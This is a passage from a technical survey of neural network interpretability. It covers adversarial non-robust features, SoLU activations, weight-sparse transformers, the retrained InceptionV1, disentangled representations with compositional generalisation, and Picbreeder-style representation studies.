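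*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the dataset. In one, each new label is random, so it has no connection to what a person sees in the picture. In the other, the new label depends on the original class, so every dog might be relabelled "cat". A network that learned that dog shapes mean "cat" would get ordinary dogs wrong, but networks still learned enough from the invisible patterns to classify ordinary images. This second version also answers the objection that the alterations might have added faint traces of visible cat features, because the dog's much stronger visible features point to the wrong answer.

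*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* raises a different objection, that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data and only exploit blind spots in one network's weights. It calls these examples "adversarial bugs". Non-robust features would then explain only some adversarial examples. The main result still holds, because another network could not learn to classify new photographs from a blind spot peculiar to the first.

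A more serious problem for the present question is that people might be able to understand features they can't see. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to people because they are so brittle. But a pattern too faint to see might make sense once amplified, for example as a fine texture typical of fur. The experiment shows that networks can generalise from information that people don't notice. It doesn't show whether people could learn to describe that information, or whether the network mixes it with other features in the same neurons. Even so, the result is a difficulty for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand whatever a generalising network learns.

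Adversarial training shows what happens when a network can't rely on such patterns. At each step, it finds the small alteration $\delta$ that most increases the loss on a training image $x$ with label $y$, and then adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the alteration small. In the pixel example, a limit of 0.2 per pixel would make the invisible pattern useless, so the network would have to rely on something else.

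According to the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), the robust features that remain also generalise well and correspond better to what people see. Accurate classification therefore doesn't require patterns that people can't see. However, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images, which is expected if the brittle patterns carry real information about the class. On altered images, the adversarially trained network, which has the more human-like features, is more accurate.

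## Architectures built or changed to be readable, and what they cost

Designers can also build a network so that its parts are easier to read. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is trivial if performance doesn't matter, since anyone can replace a network with a linear regression. The harder question is how much worse a readable network performs than an ordinary one of the same size, trained with the same data and compute.

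### Neurons that compete

Elhage and colleagues published this work a few months before their toy models of superposition. They wanted features to line up with single neurons, so they changed the activation function in the neuron layers of a transformer. The usual function, GeLU, is a smooth relative of ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), makes the neurons in a layer compete:

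$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The function multiplies each neuron's input $x_i$ by a fraction that depends on the whole layer. The fractions add up to 1. A neuron whose input is far above the others gets most of that total, while several neurons with equal inputs split it.

Suppose a layer has eight neurons. One feature gives a single neuron an input of 4, and another gives four neurons an input of 2 each. The features start out equally strong, because the squared inputs add up to 16 in both cases.

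| Input | After SoLU | After SoLU and normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron at 4, seven at 0 | One at 3.5, seven at 0 | One at 2.6, seven at −0.4 |
| Four neurons at 2, four at 0 | Four at 0.44, four at 0 | Four at 1, four at −1 |

After SoLU, a feature with its own neuron is about four times as strong as one spread across four neurons. This favours giving features their own neurons during training.

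SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues removed this loss by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the layer's average from every activation and divides by the standard deviation. With it, models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%. The new models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, but the researchers found no overall pattern.

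Some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each of ten models without knowing which models used SoLU. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading passages that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it.

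In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the share of neurons judged interpretable rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU, and it scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model. The competition between neurons may therefore account for only part of the gain.

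### What the normalisation let back in

The last column of the table shows a problem with the repair. Normalisation makes the two features equally strong again, so later layers can use the feature spread across four neurons as easily as the one with its own neuron. But the researchers read activations before normalisation, where the spread-out feature is faint and easy to miss.

The algebra makes the problem clearer. Normalisation gives the same result if every activation in the layer doubles or halves, so the shared denominator in SoLU cancels out:

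$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

Dividing by the total therefore has no effect on the model's output. It only shrinks the numbers that researchers read when many neurons are active together. This changes which passages rank as a neuron's strongest, which could account for some of the improvement in readability. But the exponential remains after normalisation, so strong inputs are still amplified relative to weak ones.

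Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features by comparing activations before and after normalisation. One of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to involve something unrelated after normalisation than before. The check was informal and not blind, but the effect was large.

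Performance fell when SoLU discouraged models from mixing features and recovered when normalisation allowed mixing again. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence that models mix features because it improves performance. They had originally added normalisation to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and these effects could also explain some of the recovery.

They have since become more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron that is monosemantic when strongly active may not be monosemantic in general. The problem gets worse when designers try to make the strongest activations tidy. A commenter on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary posted on LessWrong, extends the worry to the whole field, suggesting that when researchers look for methods that make models readable with almost no drawbacks, the ones that seem to succeed may be those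 too weak to detect what is still hidden in the model.

### Transformers with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted a network's connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

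The rotated car and cat neurons show why this could help. The next layer needed only two nonzero weights to read the original neurons, one for each score, but four to read the rotated ones. If it were limited to two nonzero weights, it would have to use the original, readable neurons. Unlike ReLU, this limit also encourages readable representations in linear parts of a network, such as the residual stream.

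At the start of training, any weight can be nonzero. After each step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training. A weight at zero can return if the next update makes it large enough. The models also have a milder limit on activations, which leaves about a quarter of them nonzero wherever it applies.

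To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it:

1. They attached a switch to every node, meaning every neuron and every single channel through which a layer reads, writes or passes information.
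2. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training data.
3. A second round of training adjusted the switches, but not the model's weights, to reduce the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node left on. Since a switch has no slope to follow, this training used the slope of a smooth curve in its place.
4. They then chose the number of nodes that gave a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

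A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable loss on the training distribution. Leaving only the circuit active preserved performance on the task, and switching off only the circuit severely reduced it.

### Circuits small enough to read

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first layer detect the opening quotation mark. One is active for both single and double marks, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to determine which kind to copy to the end of the string.

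A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the circuit closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average also falls to 0.1, and the circuit closes it with one bracket instead of two.

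Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit, and the full model made it on long lists. They could also make the model fail by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. Dense models of similar ability also made the error on long lists. The algorithm is therefore readable but generalises badly to long lists. Predicting out-of-distribution errors is a harder test of an explanation than describing behaviour on familiar inputs.

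These circuits are favourable examples, because the researchers interpreted only three by hand, chose them because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. The parts of a circuit can also have other functions. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 edges, and the components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues report that nodes in the more complex circuits are often still polysemantic, though much less so than in dense models.

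*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a successor to this work, examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It tests one of the sparse models trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M as another dense comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in the dense ones. Zero weights should be left out of this fraction because they need no explanation. If they were counted, a model with 999 zero weights in every 1,000 would score 99.9% even if nobody understood any of the others.

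### Trading loss against circuit size

Gao and colleagues plotted each model's circuit size against its loss on the training distribution, their measure of capability. Lower is better on both axes. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero produced smaller circuits but a higher loss. Because the models shared an architecture and training data, this comparison isolates the trade-off between capability and readability, which the comparisons across vision models could not do.

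The trade-off improves with size. When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the same number of nonzero weights, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. Doubling the width this way halves the average number of connections per neuron and leaves more possible positions for the nonzero weights. The result fits the toy models' prediction that a network could split its polysemantic neurons if it had more neurons without more computation. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

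Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Zimmermann and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their ResNet-50, whose readability score fell through most of training as its accuracy rose.

The trade-off also depends on how readability is measured. Gao and colleagues tested how well a circuit works when each activation can take only two values, since an on/off signal is easier to explain than one whose strength also matters. Wider models again tended to do better on this noisier measure, but setting more weights to zero generally made the circuits harder to simplify in this way. Sparser models had fewer connections to explain, but the strength of each signal may have mattered more.

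### The price of sparse weights

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the fastest circuits on a graphics processor multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip scattered zeros. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the more flexible circuits that could skip the zeros perform about 60 trillion.

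Better methods could make sparse models more efficient. For example, many of their neurons stop responding during training and contribute nothing. But Gao and colleagues expect that scattered sparse weights will never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised hardware, and that training leading models this way will remain infeasible. They suggest building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, then looking for the same patterns in larger models.

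They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations, called bridges, between the activations of the two. When they changed a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. If this works for more complex behaviour, researchers could keep the efficient dense model and train a sparse one only on a narrow task they want to understand.

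### InceptionV1 retrained

SoLU and sparse weights both restrict what a network can do, but Cammarata argues that ordinary improvements can make a network readable without restricting it. The main example is InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. When researchers first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

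The original network had already shown signs of training badly. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes messy filters in the first layer, where most vision networks have clean detectors for edges and colours. It suggests that the training signal was not reaching the early layers well, and notes that the network predates batch normalisation and Adam, two techniques that make deep networks easier to train. Cammarata diagnosed architectural problems that made the late layers "overflow".

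Better tools could explain part of the change, since researchers made the first judgement years earlier with cruder methods. But when Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, so the architecture seems to matter.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Elhage and colleagues had seen something similar in language models. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had several neurons for particular hexadecimal characters.

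In the basic toy models of superposition, features occur independently, so a network with too few neurons can only drop a feature or make it share neurons with an unrelated one. But *Toy Models of Superposition* also covers correlated features, which such a network can merge into one direction. Real features are often related too. For example, a small image classifier can merge sports cars with estate cars and still have a neuron that a person can describe. It then loses the distinction between them, which should appear as lower accuracy on classes that differ only in that detail.

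### Growth into neighbouring territory

Cammarata explains most neurons that still look polysemantic by "recursive generalization", the pattern behind the neuron that went from "iy" to "do it yourself". A neuron starts by responding to one thing and adds related cases, then cases related to those, so two of its cases may have nothing obvious in common. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, gives the example of a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers that spreads to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

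If superposition explains why features share a neuron, those features should tend to be ones that rarely occur together, and the choice among them should be largely arbitrary. Recursive generalisation would instead tend to combine related features, including ones that often occur together, such as flowers and the dogs among them. To test these explanations, researchers could train the same network several times from different starting weights and check whether similar combinations keep appearing.

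高 describes a different test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No path bypassed the layer, so everything had to pass through those ten neurons. They remained readable but responded to a wider range of features. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered a range of round shapes.

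This result counts against the idea that a network short of neurons always makes unrelated features share them. But curves and round shapes are common in photographs, and common features didn't share neurons in the toy networks either. Narrowing a late layer, where features such as a particular breed of dog are rare, would be a harder test. The small versions of the whole network come closer to that test, if they still classify images reasonably well.

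### The car-and-dog circuit

Much of the early support for superposition came from one circuit in InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a car detector whose signal appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal among unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

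According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, which includes many dogs and the fronts of cars. They then pass their signal to later neurons for cars and for dogs. The original mistake came partly from a method that generates an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained far more dogs than cars, so the method kept producing dogs.

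Other examples also support the V shape that Cammarata sees in the cat-and-car neuron. 高 reports that fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat raise its activation, while balls, wheels and round faces lower it. These examples make the V shape more convincing than cats and cars alone would, because flames and fireboats have little else in common with cats.

### How far the InceptionV1 result goes

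The essay's opening summary gives the figure of 99% to 100% but does not specify who judged the neurons, whether the judges knew which network they were looking at, or what counted as easy to interpret. The standard matters because, as 高 explains, Cammarata calls a network clean if its organisation is coherent, even if a neuron does more than one thing. A neuron whose response has spread from flowers to broccoli might meet that standard but fail a test of monosemanticity. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

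The summary also gives no accuracy figures. Changes that help deep layers learn would normally raise accuracy, and if they did so here, they improved both performance and readability. Similarly, the more accurate of the two ResNet-50 versions that Dreyer and colleagues compared had clearer neurons. If accuracy stayed the same or fell, the result would be weaker evidence on whether good performance and readability go together.

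Cammarata reportedly expects better models to be easier to read in general. Zimmermann and colleagues found the opposite tendency across 835 networks, and the original InceptionV1 had the highest average score. Their average covered almost every layer and used only extreme activations, whereas Cammarata's figure is for the last layer. Scores in their study also dropped in the last tenth of the network, so InceptionV1 could have an unreadable last layer and still do well overall. Running their automated test on the old and new versions would show whether the improvement appears on a measure that Cammarata did not choose.

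### Comparing the prices

| Change | Held fixed | Gain in readability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | Size and data | Much clearer neurons on first inspection | Performance of a model 30–50% smaller |
| SoLU with normalisation | Size, data and nearly all compute | Quickly explained neurons up from 35% to 60%, but from 33% to 42% in the largest model | Almost no loss of performance, but some mixing moves into weak activations |
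| Sparse weights | Loss on the training distribution | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100–1,000 times the compute |
| InceptionV1 retrained | Size and data | Readable neurons in the last layer up from almost none to 99–100% | Unclear without accuracy figures |

The performance losses are easier to compare as the extra compute needed to reach the same performance. A model that performs as if it were 30% to 50% smaller would need to be about 1.4 to 2 times larger to make up the difference, which takes about that much more compute on the same data. SoLU alone therefore needs far less extra compute than sparse weights. The gains in readability have no common unit. A person can explain a neuron in two minutes without being able to trace the circuit it belongs to, and only Gao and colleagues measured circuits.

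The performance losses may differ because the mixing has different causes. A shortage of neurons would explain SoLU's loss in performance before the extra normalisation. If the mixing comes from poor training instead, as Cammarata believes it did in InceptionV1, better training could remove it without reducing performance. Both explanations could be true, since one result comes from language models with a vast number of rare features and the other from an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Retraining a language model with and without improvements like Cammarata's, then measuring its loss and examining its circuits, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

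## Whether separated factors help with new combinations

Research on disentangled representations starts from the hope that a network will handle new combinations of properties, such as colour and shape, better if it represents each property separately.

The usual test is to train a network on some combinations of properties and test it on others. For example, a network trained on red squares and blue circles might be tested on blue squares. *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) defines the test more generally, requiring that no combination in the test set occurs in training but that each individual value does. Success is called compositional or systematic generalisation, and is one kind of out-of-distribution generalisation. A network trained only on red squares and blue circles could identify the shape from the colour alone, so researchers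 usually train on many combinations and hold some out for testing.

### The β-VAE

The standard way to push a network towards separate factors is the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It is a version of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two parts. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called latents, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. For each latent, the encoder gives a mean and a spread instead of an exact value, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from that range. Training maximises

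$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

In the first term, $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over latents and $p(x|z)$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the original image. This term is high when the latents contain enough information to rebuild the image. The second term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed distribution, $p(z)$, in which the latents are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight of this penalty is $\beta$, which is 1 in an ordinary VAE. A larger value encourages separation more strongly.

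For a single latent with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. A latent that carries no information about the image keeps a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its penalty is zero. A latent with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8, or 15.2 if $\beta = 4$. Using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that. Two latents that both encode an object's size incur a penalty twice for the same information, so training favours latents that encode different things.

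### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

Suppose that images differ only in size $s$ and brightness $b$, which are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The mixtures $(s-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s+b)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and have the same distribution as the originals. A decoder that converts the mixtures back to size and brightness before drawing would produce the same images, equally often, as a decoder that takes size and brightness directly. No number of unlabelled images could therefore show whether the latents should be size and brightness or the two mixtures.

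Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved that thoroughly mixed alternatives like these exist for any set of two or more independent factors, whatever their distributions. Choosing one set requires something besides the images, such as a few labels or a bias in the method. The β-VAE has such a bias because its encoder adds noise to each latent separately, so a rotation can change the penalty. Whether the latents it favours match the properties people would name depends on the data.

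### Conflicting results

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, describe mixed evidence on whether disentangled representations help. Some studies, including one by Higgins and colleagues, reported that these representations needed less data or did better out of distribution, but Locatello and colleagues found no significant advantage. Montero and colleagues (2021) concluded that a model's ability to combine familiar factors in new ways can be largely independent of how disentangled its representations are, and Xu and colleagues (2022) found that even well-disentangled representations did not guarantee better out-of-distribution results. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, also describe mixed evidence. Among the positive results, they cite van Steenkiste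 and colleagues (2019), whose networks learned visual reasoning puzzles from fewer examples when the representation was disentangled.

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because learning a task from fewer examples is different from handling a combination that was missing from training. If one latent encodes colour, a colour classifier can ignore the others, so it needs few examples. But if the encoder was never trained on a blue square, it may give the wrong latents for one. Even if the latents are right, the decoder may produce the wrong output for that combination.

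### Drawing a bump in a new place

Liang and colleagues used no encoder and instead supplied the separate factors directly. Their convolutional decoder received the horizontal and vertical positions of a blurry spot through separate input neurons and had to draw the spot in a small greyscale image. Training covered every horizontal and every vertical position, but left out all combinations that placed the spot in one region, either the centre of the image or a corner.

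The decoder mostly failed in the missing region. It drew several bumps instead of one, which lined up with the requested position horizontally or vertically. Its output was close to the sum of two memorised patterns, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical. This happened with every position encoding Liang and colleagues tried, and fully connected decoders gave similar results.

To find out where the separation was lost, they measured it in each layer with the score

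$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{g_{xx} + g_{yy}}$$

Here $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ measure how much the layer's activations change when the bump moves slightly sideways or slightly upwards, and $g_{xy}$ measures how much those two changes overlap. The score is 1 if the changes are at right angles and 0.5 if they are identical. The score declined through the layers, although the task did not require this. Moving a round bump sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in directions at right angles to each other, so a perfect decoder would score 1 at its output.

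Liang and colleagues restored composition in two ways. One was to give each horizontal and each vertical position its own learned image, which later layers combined. This worked only when they added penalties that pushed each learned image towards a simple pattern, which turned out to be a stripe across the picture. Without the penalties, the decoder had the lowest error on familiar combinations but the highest error in the missing region, so anyone choosing between the versions by ordinary test error would have picked the wrong one.

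The other method changed only the training data. For images $N$ pixels wide, they made $2N$ pictures of stripes, each showing a single coordinate. A decoder trained only on stripes drew a plus sign when given a new pair of coordinates. When they added some bumps from outside the missing region to the training data, the decoder drew proper bumps inside that region. The amount of data needed grew in proportion to $N$, compared with $N^3$ for training on bumps alone. Doubling the image width therefore required about twice as many examples instead of eight times as many. This comparison counted a drawing as correct if its darkest pixel was in the right place, so a plus sign could also count as correct.

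In both cases, the decoder learned to draw each factor in the output image before combining them. But not all of its neurons kept the coordinates separate. In Liang and colleagues' examples, early neurons responded to stripes, while later ones responded to a bump in one particular place. The later neurons are easy to describe but mix the two coordinates, just as a neuron for red squares mixes colour with shape. Success on new combinations depended on how the network combined the factors, which it had to do somewhere.

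### Sharing layers between factors

Li tested separate processing more directly, on a task with two answers. Each input merged two items, such as two pictures, and the network had to name the class of each. For example, when the first picture belonged to class 3, the second came from classes 3 to 7 in training and from classes 8, 9, 0, 1 and 2 in the test. Li split each network at some layer into two branches, one for each answer, and kept the number of neurons the same where possible.

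Accuracy on new combinations was higher when the branches shared no hidden layers than when they shared all of them, and it generally fell as they shared more. The pattern appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and several other architectures. Li attributes this to training reusing distinctions the network has already learned. If colour is easier to learn than shape, a shared network partly uses what it has learned about colour to predict shape, which works until a colour appears with a new shape. But splitting a fully connected layer into two halves also removes about half of its connections, so separation was not the only thing that changed.

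Factors can also become mixed as a network works through a sequence. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) studied how recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, estimated two hidden variables. In a network with fixed internal connections, the estimates looked separate after one observation but entangled after the last. In a fully trained network, they stayed separate.

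### What separate factors can do on their own

Lippl and Stachenfeld developed a theory for kernel models, which keep the representation fixed. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components the inputs share. A red square is then equally similar to a blue square and to a red circle, and less similar to a blue circle.

For inputs with two components, $z_1$ and $z_2$, they prove that the model's output has the form

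$$f = \begin{cases} f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2) & \text{for a pair in the training set} \\ f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) & \text{for a new pair} \end{cases}$$

The term $f_{12}$ lets the model memorise any answer for a training pair. A new pair has no such term, so the model can only add up what it has learned about each component. With more than two components, the sum can also include any smaller combinations that occurred in training.

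A purely additive model, which sums a colour term and a shape term, can predict a price that consists of a colour charge plus a shape charge. It fails when the correct output is 1 for red squares and blue circles but 0 for red circles and blue squares. If blue squares are missing from training, a purely additive model that fits the other three cases must output $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$ for a blue square instead of 0.

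These models also cannot infer that A matches C from A matching B and B matching C. Suppose there are two groups of matching items, {P, Q} and {R, S}. The model would need high values for $f_1(P) + f_2(Q)$ and $f_1(R) + f_2(S)$, but low values for $f_1(P) + f_2(S)$ and $f_1(R) + f_2(Q)$. This is impossible because the first two sums contain the same four terms as the last two, so both pairs have the same total. The models can infer that A is larger than C when A is larger than B and B is larger than C, because they can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other.

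### Two ways to miss a rule

Even when adding is the right rule, training may not find it. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one problem a memorisation leak. Gradient descent spreads an answer over all the available terms, so part of it ends up in $f_{12}$, which is missing for new pairs. In a task of adding two hidden values, this multiplies every answer for a new pair by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

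where $S$ is the share of the representation that encodes each single component, and $p$ is the number of values that appear in training with every possible partner. If $S$ is 0.4 for each component, the remaining 0.2 encodes the specific pair. With $p = 1$ the factor is 0.67, so the model gives 4 when the correct sum is 6. With $p = 4$ it gives about 5.3.

If the representation encodes only the separate components, $S$ is 0.5 and the model gives exactly 6. Complete separation is therefore best for this task. But a linear readout of such a representation can only add the contributions of the components, so it could not learn to group red squares with blue circles even if all four combinations were in the training set.

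The other problem is that a model can learn a shortcut. In one task, a context signal indicates which of two features decides the answer. Each feature has six possible values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The hardest version leaves out all nine pairs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Of the 27 remaining pairs, 18 have the answer "category 1" when the first feature decides, and 18 have the answer "category 2" when the second decides. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the training answers right from the context alone and memorise the rest. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for every missing pair. The kernel models got either all of those pairs right or all of them wrong, depending on details such as depth and the choice of nonlinearity.

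Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on image versions of both tasks. The networks underestimated new sums, as predicted, and did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task. The theory does not cover everything such networks can do, because their representations can change during training. But it shows how two laboratories could test equally disentangled representations and get opposite results. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest this is why the literature is so divided.

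### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues also ask whether a network captures the regularities in its task, but they compare networks whose outputs already match. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective produces a "fractured entangled representation", which splits one concept into several disconnected mechanisms (fracture) and lets behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other (entanglement). They contrast this with the ideal, a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and little interference between mechanisms.

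Their main example is a picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. Recording one neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture, so a person can see everything that neuron does.

The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose which ones to breed. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated the chosen pictures and gradually added neurons and connections. Visitors had no set target and often changed direction when they saw something interesting. In the skull's lineage, left–right symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and only later the skull.

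To make the second skull, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an equivalent one with ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The two skulls look the same, but pictures of the networks' neurons look different. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and only the output is symmetric.

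Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture without any recognisable meaning. The researchers selected the published examples but released the full set.

Kumar and colleagues consider it unlikely that the trained network has the same tidy features along other axes, as in the example of the rotated car and cat neurons. They point out that many of its neurons contain fine, irregular patterns that look little like a skull. The difference between the networks also remained when they looked at the activations along their main directions of variation, and when they moved the weights in random directions instead of one at a time.

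The two networks have different representations but agree on every pixel, so equal outputs do not imply equal representations. Their agreement also leaves no new pixels for testing which network generalises better. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case of two representations that match on observed data but disagree under intervention. Here the interventions are changes to the weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that these changes matter because learning also works by changing weights, so a network should learn a new skull more easily if small changes to its weights all produce sensible skulls. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training either network on a second skull.

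### Training towards the tidy solution

Kumar and colleagues doubted that conventional gradient descent would find such tidy networks without some change to the method. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same kind of picture. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring but trained new weights, some intermediate patterns became symmetric. They also started from a dense network and pruned it repeatedly. Whenever two neurons in a layer had nearly the same activation pattern, they removed one, and they retrained the network after each round. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left a much more regular network. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not produce this regularity, so which connections remained mattered more than how many.

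Do and colleagues also varied the depth by up to three layers in either direction, and the score for each picture peaked at one depth and dropped quickly on both sides. The score was the share of nonzero weights that could change slightly while a vision–language model still recognised the object in the picture. A weight with almost no effect on the output would also pass this test, so the score partly measures robustness and not only organisation.

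Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training loss instead. (Two of them, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the original hypothesis.) They trained a second, small network alongside the main one to compress its activation patterns and rebuild them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}}$$

The main network reduces the second term by making its patterns regular enough to compress. The small network is trained only on the activations it already reconstructs best, which keeps it from adapting to the irregular ones. On a Picbreeder butterfly, this produced more symmetric neurons in successful runs. However, the result varied with the random starting weights, and the network drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

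The more informative test used grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising. Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and recorded when accuracy on the other half reached 99%. They applied the penalty either to neurons or to attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens. The small network compressed either one component's values across many problems or a whole layer's values on a single problem. All the runs in the table also used weight decay.

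| Patterns to compress | Median steps to generalise | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 | 7 of 8 |
| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 8 of 8 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 8 of 8 |

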